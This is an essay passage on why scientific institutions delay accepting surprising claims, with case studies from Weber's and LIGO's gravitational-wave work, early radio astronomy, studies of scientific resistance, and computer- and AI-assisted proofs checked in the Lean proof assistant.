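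Franklin replies that the critics had already checked. They ran Weber's preferred method on their own data, searched for longer pulses, exchanged tapes and programs, and still found nothing. Weber had also suggested that a bar might store energy and release it when a weak wave arrived, which would make it more sensitive than anyone thought. To test this, Ronald Drever in Glasgow fed weak pulses into a bar for two months, and none became detectable.

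Franklin has the better case, mainly because of Weber's errors. Even someone who doesn't know what gravitational waves are like can know that the same wave did not reach Maryland and Rochester four hours apart. In this case everyone knew there was nothing to find, and Weber's procedure found something anyway. Collins is more convincing about the null results, which were hard to interpret on their own. The two also disagree less than the argument sometimes suggests. Collins says he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational, and Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, grants that the case is not typical of experiments in physics.

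The rejection took about six years. Much of that went into building bars and collecting data, so it is hard to call it slow.

### The cost of LIGO

Physicists kept improving Weber's design, cooling the bars to reduce thermal noise, but all the bar projects had stopped taking data by 2016. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) reports that laser detectors also recorded nothing like Weber's events once they became far more sensitive than the bars.

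In the early 1990s LIGO's laser detectors had an estimated cost of over 200 million dollars, and many astronomers feared that the project would take money from telescopes. In 1991 Tyson testified in Congress that it was too early to fund the full-size detectors, and the Princeton astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker said the country should wait for a cheaper and more reliable method. According to Nautilus' *Gravity's Kiss*, Rees, by then one of Britain's leading astronomers, also had a reputation among gravitational-wave physicists for being unenthusiastic. In slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, Collins remarks that specialists assess small projects but generalists assess big ones, because the money for big projects could go to so many other things.

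The astronomers were arguing about priorities; most of them did not doubt that gravitational waves exist. They were also right about the first version of LIGO, which observed on and off from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. Its supporters could answer that they needed to build the first version to learn how to build the second.

### How an interferometer works

LIGO has two detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, about 3,000 kilometres apart. Each is L-shaped, with arms four kilometres long. A half-silvered mirror at the corner sends half of a laser beam down each arm. Mirrors at the far ends reflect the two beams back to the corner, where they recombine. If the arms are exactly the right lengths, the peaks of one light wave meet the troughs of the other and almost no light reaches the sensor. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other,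 so the beams no longer cancel and the sensor registers the change.

For a strain of 10⁻²¹ the difference in length is

ΔL = h × L = 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m,

about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. LIGO's discovery paper, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016), explains how the instrument can register this. Extra mirrors make the light travel back and forth in each arm, which multiplies the effect by 300. The main mirrors weigh 40 kilograms each and hang from four-stage pendulums that isolate them from the shaking of the ground.

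Weber's bar vibrated mostly at its own resonant frequency, whatever had disturbed it. The mirrors of an interferometer follow a gravitational wave as it passes, so physicists can see the wave's shape and compare it with a prediction.

### A secret false signal

In 2009 the scientists of LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, agreed to let a group of about five colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data. Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, by two LIGO scientists, describes how the alert system reported a strong signal one night in September 2010, with the shape expected from two merging black holes. The team had agreed not to look at the data channels that recorded whether a fake signal had been added.

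The researchers spent six months checking the signal and writing a paper, not knowing that the signal was fake. Some wanted to claim a detection, others only "evidence", and others wanted to wait for a second event. In March 2011 more than 300 of them met in a California hotel, with about 100 more online, and voted to submit the paper. Jay Marx, the laboratory's director, opened an envelope after the vote and told them about the fake signal.

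The exercise blindly tested the whole procedure, including the people. The signal might have been real or planted, so neither scientists who thought the detectors were too weak to find anything nor those who longed for a discovery could assume they were right. Before they had a real discovery to defend, the exercise also forced about 700 people to decide how much evidence was enough. Weber's group had never committed itself to a standard in advance, and Levine's random numbers show how much freedom that left.

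An injected signal has the shape that theorists expect, so finding it does not show that real waves have that shape. In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) followed the arguments over an earlier injection for 18 months, and he thinks that the data alone did not decide what people concluded, even with fake signals. The 2010 exercise partly supports him, since the scientists had to negotiate every word of the paper's title. But they found the signal and recognised what it was meant to look like.

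### 14 September 2015

The rebuilt detectors were four days from their first official observing run when a signal arrived at 09:50:45 Universal Time. It reached Livingston first and Hanford 6.9 milliseconds later, within the 10 milliseconds that a wave takes to travel between them. Its frequency rose from 35 to 150 hertz in about a fifth of a second, and its strain peaked at 10⁻²¹. LIGO's software reported the signal within three minutes.

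The shape showed what had caused it. Two bodies that circle each other produce two wave cycles per orbit, so at 150 hertz they were completing 75 orbits a second. The rate at which the frequency rose implied a total mass M of at least 70 Suns. By Newton's law, their distance apart was

r = (G × M ÷ ω²)^⅓ ≈ 350 km,

where G is the gravitational constant and ω is 2π × 75 per second. Only black holes can pack so much mass into so little space. A full calculation gave two black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses, which merged about 1.3 billion light years away and turned three solar masses into gravitational waves.

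The team first asked whether this was another fake signal. A member of the old injection group said that nobody had been authorised to inject anything yet. His colleagues checked the secret channel anyway and found it empty. They then considered sabotage, which would have required someone to insert matching signals at two sites and erase the traces from dozens of data channels. They found nothing suspicious in those channels.

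They also checked whether an ordinary disturbance had caused the signal. Each site has seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors, and the staff had measured how strongly the detectors respond to vibrations, sounds and magnetic fields. Nothing the sensors recorded at the time could account for more than 6 per cent of the signal. These checks were essential because shifting the records, as Weber had done, can't reveal a disturbance that affects both sites at once.

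To estimate the chance of an accident, the team used 16 days of data and shifted one detector's record again and again. Each shift gives another 16 days of purely accidental coincidences, and about 1.5 million shifts give the equivalent of 67,400 years. One search, which looked for any burst that appeared at both sites, found that noise would produce such a strong event less than once in 22,500 years. The main search looked for the shapes that Einstein's theory predicts for merging bodies and put the rate at less than once in 203,000 years. The probability of such an accident during the 16 days was therefore below

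(16 ÷ 365) ÷ 203,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in five million. Physicists call this more than 5.1 standard deviations, and their usual requirement for a discovery is five. After more data had come in, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) raised the figure to 5.3.

The team reused its checklist from 2010, but some members still thought it wrong to announce a discovery from one event. A probable second signal on 12 October persuaded nearly all of them, and a clear one followed in late December. The team announced the discovery on 11 February 2016, 150 days after the first signal and on the day its paper appeared.

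### Why physicists accepted it

According to FBK Magazine's report on Collins's account, mainstream scientists accepted the result without dispute. The remaining doubters were people such as the writer of an online paper arguing that black holes do not exist. The confirmation lag was therefore close to zero, although no other kind of detector had recorded the event. Virgo was not running, and no telescope had detected a flash that physicists could firmly link to the merger.

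Part of the reason is that physicists already had good evidence for gravitational waves. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two dense stars orbiting each other, and later observations showed the orbit shrinking just as expected if gravitational waves were carrying energy away. LIGO's waves also fitted what astronomers knew about the galaxy, which the waves Weber reported had contradicted.

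The signal was also much better evidence than an excess of coincidences. The same rising wave was visible in the records of both detectors, and when the team subtracted the predicted shape, only ordinary noise remained. A programming error might create seven extra coincidences a day, but it would be very unlikely to produce a waveform that matches the orbit of two black holes. The two LIGO detectors share a design and a team, so their agreement was weaker evidence than independent replication, but local noise at Hanford is independent of local noise at Livingston.

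The collaboration also had more than 1,000 members, including most of the scientists competent to find a mistake, and they had done much of their arguing before publication. During five months of internal checks, they did some of the checking that outsiders had done in Weber's case. But this left few experts who had no stake in the result. Collins himself believed in the signal by the Thursday of the first week, but he thinks a sociologist must still explain the lack of doubt without simply answering that the waves were real. He expects physicists to judge future detectors by whether they find such signals.

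### The neutron-star merger of 2017

On 17 August 2017 LIGO and Virgo recorded waves from two merging neutron stars, the very dense remains of exploded stars. About 1.7 seconds after the merger signal ended, NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. Astronomers used the waves to work out a rough direction and distance, and within eleven hours they found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light years away.

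Gamma-ray detectors and optical telescopes provided the check that physicists had lacked in 2016. They work differently from an interferometer, so a fault in LIGO could not have produced what they recorded. The timing also showed that gravitational waves travel at almost exactly the speed of light. A gap of 1.7 seconds after 130 million years of travel implies a difference in speed of about four parts in 10¹⁶, or somewhat more if the gamma rays left later than the waves.

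The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder did not count the event as a confirmed prediction. On her blog, Backreaction (2019), she pointed out that LIGO's automatic system had not sent out an alert for it, so outsiders could not know what had happened before the official announcement. She had no reason to suspect anything improper. Her objection has some force for the gamma rays, because Fermi's public alert came first. It is much weaker for the point of light, which astronomers found by searching galaxies in the region and at the distance that LIGO and Virgo had given them.

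## Why institutions delay, and how often they are right

Physicists accepted LIGO's first signal almost at once, while doctors took more than 150 years to make the microscope a routine tool. Every case had some stubborn people, even where acceptance came quickly, so stubbornness can't explain much of the difference, and the way institutions work explains more.

### Sources of delay

The simplest cause of delay is a shortage of good instruments. A learned society can check a surprising report only if somebody its members trust has a device about as good as the discoverer's. Until then they have only a written description, which may be worthless. *Instrumentation* (Schechner 2016) compares many Renaissance accounts of new instruments to science fiction, because they described devices that nobody had built or could have built with the materials and skills of the time. Waiting for a working copy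 was therefore sensible. An institution can shorten the wait by ordering a copy, as the Royal Society did when it asked Hooke for a stronger microscope.

Busy people judge a claim by the discoverer's reputation, which they can look up in minutes, because checking the claim takes weeks. Reputation is of some use, since someone who has been careful for twenty years is probably still careful, but it is little help in judging whether a particular result is an artefact. Blondlot's good name protected N-rays in this way. In his 1961 article on resistance, Bernard Barber retold a story about a paper that reached the British Association for the Advancement of Science without its author's name. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning that Lord Rayleigh, one of Britain's leading physicists, had written it.

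Professional interests cause delay because expertise keeps its value only while the field stays roughly as it is. According to *Common sense*, an article on research into traditional medicine, scientists who identify promising work outside their own field may make their earlier work look misguided and may lose grants and chances to present their findings. These risks can cause delay even when everyone is honest, because people easily find reasons to doubt a result that threatens their living. Professional interests can also speed up acceptance. Several of Blondlot's colleagues in Nancy built up publication lists by confirming his rays.

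Some institutions protect their unity by requiring members to agree in public. One member's statement then commits everyone, so it has to wait until the most cautious members are satisfied or at least willing to keep quiet. The Jesuits had such rules, and the LIGO collaboration also announced its discovery as a group, after five months of internal checks. These rules delay what an institution announces more than what its members believe. They do the most harm when outsiders are not free to contradict the agreed position, though physicists outside LIGO were free to do so.

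The costs of the two possible mistakes are also unequal. Suppose an editor thinks a claim is true with probability *p*. Let *W* be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. The editor should accept if

(1 − p) × W < p × R, which means p > W ÷ (W + R).

If wrongly accepting a claim does nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one (an invented figure), the editor should wait until the claim is more than 90 per cent likely to be true. If the two errors were equally harmful, anything above 50 per cent would be enough.

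Whether such caution is reasonable depends on whose interests the editor considers. Readers blame a journal for printing nonsense, but they rarely hear about a good paper it turned down. An editor who thinks only of the journal will therefore be more cautious than is good for science. *Science and prizes* describes how prize committees also avoid risk by waiting for experts to endorse a discovery, which can take so long that the scientist dies first.

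*The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) defends some of this conservatism on the grounds that scientists would otherwise constantly have to turn to new paradigms. That is a good reason to be slow to accept a theory that thousands of people will build on, but a weaker reason to hold back an observation, since a journal can print what someone saw without endorsing the explanation.

### Radio astronomy

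A claim can also wait for years because nobody considers it their business, as happened with radio astronomy in the 1930s. Journals, observatories and funding bodies each cover particular fields. A result outside all of these fields reaches people who lack either the skill to check it or a reason to.

In 1928 Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, hired Karl Jansky, a 22-year-old physicist, to study the noise that spoiled long-distance calls by radio. *A New Window on the Universe* (Kellermann and Bouton, 2023) describes his antenna, a frame of brass pipes that turned once every 20 minutes on the wheels of a Model T Ford. With it he detected crashes from nearby thunderstorms, weaker static from distant ones, and a steady hiss that he couldn't explain.

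At first the hiss seemed to come from the Sun. But it arrived earlier each month, and Jansky's friend Melvin Skellett, who was studying for a doctorate in astronomy, recognised the pattern. The Sun returns to the same part of the sky every 24 hours. The stars return slightly sooner, because the Earth is also moving round the Sun, and over a year they gain one full day. That is

24 × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.9 minutes a day,

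or about two hours a month, which matched the shift Jansky had measured. A faulty receiver or a local source of interference would not keep time with the stars, so the hiss was very unlikely to be an artefact. It came from the direction of the centre of the Milky Way.

Jansky announced his discovery in Washington on 27 April 1933, in a 12-minute talk. His supervisor, Harald Friis, had insisted on caution, and the talk's title was "A Note on Hiss Type Atmospheric Noise". Hardly anyone reacted. Then AT&T issued a press release, the *New York Times* put the story on its front page, and a national radio network broadcast the hiss. Astronomers therefore knew about the discovery, but very few followed it up.

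The few who tried made little progress. At Harvard, Fred Whipple and Jesse Greenstein tried to explain the hiss as radiation from warm dust, but their prediction was too weak by a factor of 100,000, according to *Grote Reber* (Tyson, 2003). At the California Institute of Technology, Gennady Potapenko and a student seem to have detected the noise in 1936 with a wire and a mast. They wanted a better antenna, which would have cost $200 to $1,000, but the institute's president apparently refused and discouraged Potapenko from publishing.

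Bell Labs gave Jansky other work. Friis later claimed that Jansky had never asked to continue with what he called his star noise. Jansky's widow found this "positively unbelievable", and Kellermann and Bouton conclude from his letters that he did want to continue. His employers' decision is still easy to understand, because the country was in the Depression and a telephone company had little use for a map of the Milky Way.

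Grote Reber, a young radio engineer in Wheaton, near Chicago, wrote to Jansky to ask about working with him, and learned that Bell Labs planned no further research on the subject. He found little interest at observatories either. He later said that the astronomers knew nothing about radio, and that the noise was too faint for radio engineers to care about. In the summer of 1937 he took leave from his job and used his own money to build a dish 9.6 metres wide next to his mother's house.

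Reber expected the noise to be heat radiation, which at radio frequencies gets stronger with the square of the frequency. Jansky had worked at 20.5 megahertz. At 3,300 megahertz, Reber's first choice, the noise should have been

(3,300 ÷ 20.5)² ≈ 26,000

times as strong. He detected nothing. He rebuilt the receiver for 910 megahertz and again detected nothing. At about 160 megahertz he finally succeeded, in late 1938 according to Kellermann and Bouton and in April 1939 according to Tyson. The two failures were useful, because they suggested that the noise was not heat radiation at all.

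Reber sent a paper called "Cosmic Static" to the *Astrophysical Journal*, whose editor, Otto Struve, was sceptical. Reber had no academic post, and he later complained that the astronomers thought his work was "at best a mistake and at worse a hoax". Several of them travelled to Wheaton to inspect Reber and his equipment, and one, Gerard Kuiper, reported that the work "looked genuine". Bart Bok of Harvard warned Struve against turning down a paper that might be a great success. Tyson links the suspicion of a hoax and an inspection to Reber's later map of the sky. He also says that the manuscript "fell between fields" when Struve sent it to astronomers and radio engineers for review.

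Struve published a short version in June 1940 that left out Reber's theory of what causes the noise. Four months earlier, the *Proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers* had printed a very similar paper in full, including the theory. Reber said that Struve had sat on the paper "until it got moldy", and concluded that the engineers had done much better than the astronomers.

Reber's complaint is only partly fair. He thought the noise came from electrons passing close to ions in the gas between the stars. In the early 1950s Soviet physicists explained that it comes from electrons moving at almost the speed of light in magnetic fields. Struve had therefore published Reber's correct observation without his incorrect explanation. Nobody else had such a dish, so no referee could have repeated the observation, and sending people to look at Reber's dish was a sensible substitute.

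The lack of any responsible institution delayed radio astronomy for years, much longer than the months lost to the journal's hesitation. Jansky's discovery was not confirmed in print for seven years, and until 1945 Reber was the only person who worked on the subject steadily. His survey in *Cosmic Static* (1944) found the strongest noise in Sagittarius, with weaker peaks in Cygnus, Cassiopeia and elsewhere, and also recorded radiation from the Sun. After the war, scientists in Britain and Australia who had worked on radar took up radio astronomy. They had skills that astronomers lacked and were looking for new problems, and by 1947 Reber realised he could no longer compete with them. Struve, by then the first director of the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, credited Reber with the first radio map of the sky in a 1960 review of the book *Cosmic Radio Waves*.

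### Attempts to measure resistance

Barber's 1961 article in *Science* is the usual starting point for research on resistance by scientists, and Lederberg found 173 citations to it by 2004. Barber collected historical examples and sorted them by cause. Some scientists resisted a discovery because it contradicted their theories, their ideas about proper method or their religion. Others resisted because the discoverer had low standing, worked in another speciality or belonged to a rival school. Nearly all the discoveries in his examples turned out to be correct. The article therefore shows that these causes exist, but not how often they operate or how often they lead people to reject something false.

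The best-known remark about resistance comes from Max Planck's 1948 autobiography, where he wrote that a new truth usually wins because its opponents "gradually die out" and the next generation grows up with it (translation from *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927*, 2016). He was recalling a dispute about the theory of heat. Planck's own conduct doesn't fit the remark well. *Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* (2007) describes him as one of the earliest supporters of relativity, which he took up in his late forties. He also had great influence over what *Annalen der Physik* published, and he let Einstein publish a paper on light that Planck strongly disagreed with.

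In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond used the reception of Darwin to test Planck's remark that new scientific ideas win acceptance because their opponents die. They established when each of 67 British scientists, all adults when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, accepted that species evolve. Those who still rejected evolution ten years later were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Most of the scientists changed their minds within the ten years, so acceptance did not depend on opponents dying.

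Later studies also went against Planck's view that older scientists resist new ideas. Diamond found that age had only a weak effect on whether economic historians adopted statistical methods. Peter Messeri found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, perhaps because a secure reputation made doing so less risky. The belief that young scientists are more creative is also in doubt. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites conflicting studies, including one in which middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of the significant discoveries.

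Power may matter more than age. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) examined what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies early. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists. Their selection criteria included grants from the US National Institutes of Health (Azoulay et al., appendix), as well as citations, patents and membership of the National Academy of Sciences (Undark, *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, 2019). Of these scientists, 452 died prematurely between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61 (Inside Higher Ed).

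The economists compared the subfields in which each of the 452 had recently published with similar subfields that had not lost a star, to remove the effect of anything that made both groups grow or shrink. After a death, the number of articles by the star's collaborators fell sharply, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent on average. The additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* reports that, to the economists' surprise, these articles came mostly from people in other fields and not from the star's rivals.

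Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". The study's design is good because a star's early death has little to do with how promising the subfield is at that moment. But the result concerns who publishes, and does not show that anyone rejected a true claim. Highly cited articles can be wrong. The effect is also modest, since non-collaborators were already publishing most of this work while the star was alive. ProMarket adds that keeping outsiders away could benefit a very young field, where people need to build on one another's work. Outsiders also moved in less often where the star's collaborators were numerous or well organised enough to keep them out, so a star's death alone may change little.

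A more recent study, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who had been successful with the older methods adapted more slowly. The paper attributes such inertia more to the position and influence of established scientists than to their age.

In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan measured how long novel papers wait for recognition, using research articles from 2001 in a large citation database. They counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1 per cent in the long run, but not in the first few years. They appeared in journals with lower citation rates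 than expected, and gained their extra citations mainly from other fields.

This looks like Reber's experience on a smaller scale, although an unusual list of references is only a rough sign of a surprising claim. A slow start may also occur because readers in a distant field take longer to come across an article, rather than because they resist it.

### The cases people remember

Science for the Public's *Resistance to New Ideas* lists breakthroughs that scientists at first rejected or ignored, including Ludwig Boltzmann's argument that matter consists of atoms, and attributes this mainly to bias. Such lists are common, and each example may be accurate, but the compilers start from ideas that succeeded and look back for opposition. They leave out the vast number of rejected claims that stayed wrong, which few people would read about.

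Later scientists can also shape the stories. Some historians argue that Mendel's contemporaries ignored him less than the usual account suggests, and that the biologists arguing over priority and heredity in 1900 had reasons to present him as a forgotten founder.

A list of successes can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose scientists make 1,000 surprising claims, of which 20 are true. Institutions resist half of the true claims and 95 per cent of the false ones.

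| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Accepted | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 941 resisted claims are true, or about 1 per cent, compared with 10 of the 59 accepted claims, or 17 per cent. These institutions resist half of the true claims, but a scientist who treats their resistance as a sign of being right is still wrong about 99 times in 100.

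Suppose that historians remember all ten true claims that met resistance, but only one in a hundred of the false ones, or about nine. Their books then contain about 19 cases of resistance, and the institutions were wrong in more than half of them. A reader who knows only the books would conclude that resistance is usually a mistake.

The figure of 1 per cent is not much of a compliment to the institutions, however. If they resisted claims at random, 2 per cent of the resisted claims would be true, simply because 2 per cent of all the claims are. More generally, if a share *b* of claims is true, and institutions resist a share *t* of the true ones and *f* of the false ones, the true share of resisted claims is

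(t × b) ÷ (t × b + f × (1 − b)).

If 200 of the 1,000 claims were true instead of 20, the answer would rise from 1 per cent to about 12 per cent, even if institutions behaved as before. The result depends heavily on *b*, which nobody knows.

Counting correct verdicts is also a poor way to judge an institution. In the example, the institutions are right about 941 claims (they resist 931 false ones and accept 10 true ones). An academy that rejected everything would be right about 980, but it would never accept a discovery. Accepting 49 false claims along with ten discoveries is worthwhile if missing a discovery does at least 4.9 times as much harm as accepting a false claim. That may well be the case where people can quickly find and correct a mistake, but it may not be where patients would suffer from the mistake in the meantime.

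To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need a complete list of claims made before anyone knew how they turned out, such as every paper submitted to one journal over several decades. People who did not know the outcomes would have to decide which claims were surprising. Researchers would also need the date of each verdict, the reasons for it, and eventually a test of whether each claim was true. Testing would be the hardest part because scientists seldom return to a claim after rejecting it, so a true claim that everybody forgot would count as false.

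The closest available data cover ordinary medical papers. In 2015 Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. The editors and referees did fairly well overall, since the papers they rated lower later received fewer citations. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to referees. Citations measure influence, not truth, so the study can't show how many of the rejected papers were right.

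Even a complete archive of submissions would omit claims that people never submitted because they expected rejection. Outsiders enter a field after one of its star scientists dies, which suggests that such claims exist.

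## AI tools in research

People who write about AI in science often compare it to a telescope, but they draw different conclusions from the comparison.

In *Galileo's Telescope in the Era of AI*, Uzwyshyn calls AI the newest in a long line of instruments. A telescope extends what the eye can see, and he thinks AI extends what one person can know, because it can carry a method from one field into another. He uses the comparison to argue for more checking. AI finds false patterns as easily as true ones, and in his account Galileo made his discovery only because he kept going back to Jupiter. Repeated observation explains well why other people came to believe in Jupiter's moons, though Galileo himself was convinced after four nights.

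In a paper discussed on the Vatican Observatory's website, Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg use Galileo to argue that AI cannot produce new knowledge. They imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre, so they think the model's output would describe Galileo's view as "delusional and in no way grounded in science". The example is weaker than it looks, because the apparent sizes of the stars counted against Copernicus in 1633, and output favouring Tycho's system would have matched the view of many good astronomers. Galileo's main advantage was a telescope, which a model trained only on texts does not have. Their broader claim, that such models can only repeat what most texts contain, is hard to maintain after 2026, when AI proved theorems that no text contained.

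*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) rejects the comparison more directly: "We are not simply adopting better instruments." An astronomer reads a number off an instrument but has to interpret what a language model writes, much as they would interpret a colleague's words.

None of these writers wants institutions to check less. Anyone who accuses cautious institutions of treating AI as the Church treated Galileo therefore has to cite cases where an institution refused to make a good, available check or to accept its result.

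### Proofs too long for referees

Computer-assisted proofs raise the same problem as Jupiter's moons, because nobody can confirm them unaided. The first famous one was for the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians had reason to be careful with it, because leading experts had accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap.

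Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. Wilson explains the method in a history of Haken's work. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken needed a list of small arrangements of countries such that every map that could be the smallest contained at least one of them. Each arrangement also had to be "reducible", meaning that a four-colouring of a smaller map could be extended to a map containing the arrangement. The smallest five-colour map would then need only four colours, a contradiction.

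To show that every map contains an arrangement on the list, mathematicians give each country with *k* borders a charge of 6 − *k*. In the maps that matter, the charges always add up to 12. The mathematicians then move charge between neighbours, keeping the total the same. If this would leave a map with none of the listed arrangements without positive charge anywhere, that map cannot exist, because its charges must still add up to 12.

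Showing that an arrangement is reducible takes a computer. A ring of 14 countries around an arrangement has 199,291 essentially different colourings, and *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) puts the number of arrangements at 1,834. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader had to face, which included 85 pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

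Few people checked much of the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. According to *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, a set of comments by mathematicians from 1994, one checker had covered about 40 per cent of 400 key pages by 1981 and corrected 15 errors, and another person found a further error in 1984, all of them repairable. The comments also repeat a warning from Oscar Lanford, who had proved a theorem by computer, that anyone who relies on a program must prove it correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works. Lanford was worried about artefacts, as Grienberger had been when he suspected reflections in the lenses.

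Other mathematicians published a simpler computer proof in 1997. Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, writes that his group then proved part of the program correct, but still had to ask whether they had correctly specified what it was supposed to do. They decided they had to check the entire theorem by machine, and finished in 2005, 29 years after the original proof and well after most mathematicians had accepted the theorem.

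The proof of the Kepler conjecture was harder to referee. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, and that twelve referees worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit". According to a description of the review quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees found every assertion they checked essentially correct, but humans could not reliably check every step. The proof appeared in full in 2006 without the referees' complete certification.

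Hales was frustrated, and in 2003 he started a project to check the whole proof by computer. It was finished in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work. His group corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious one, so the referees had been right not to vouch for every step. The group also rewrote the proof during the project, so its check confirmed the theorem but not the text that the referees had read.

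### What a proof assistant checks

Hales and Gonthier used proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. HOL Light, which Hales used for most of the work, has ten basic rules, three axioms and a kernel of a few hundred lines. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the half million lines of Hales's proof or the people who wrote them.

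People still have to check that the computer has proved the right theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, as a statement about all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is worse, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

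Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

- Does the formal statement match the intended one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

The question about the statement can be the hardest to answer. AI has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of November 2026 Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume so.

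A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The mismatch casts no doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but it means the Lean check isn't evidence for the written argument.

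Kernels have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI became very good at finding them in 2026, and that for a while people found several in Lean and its rivals. Mathematicians address this much as people did with thermometers, by exporting the proof and running it through checkers written separately by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

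### One day for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

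The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, going through Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and several independent checkers accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes his own checks at the University of Waterloo. One independently written kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends and found no errors.

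Experts had done part of the checking years before. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definitions in Mathlib gave it a value there that nobody had chosen. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this value were zero, the point would count as a zero off the critical line, and this arbitrary value would make the formal hypothesis false. Two other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the statement now excludes the point explicitly. Experts had settled the wording before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge could not have chosen an easier version, even by accident.

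The confirmation lag for Alpöge's proof was one day, whereas Hales's proof took eight years to appear in full and sixteen to be checked by a machine. The lag was shorter because Alpöge's proof arrived already translated into formal steps, which Hales's group had to do by hand, and not because mathematicians had become more open-minded. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) illustrates the change with a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that an AI produced in eleven days in 2026.

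On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after Vakil posted it, according to Torres, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

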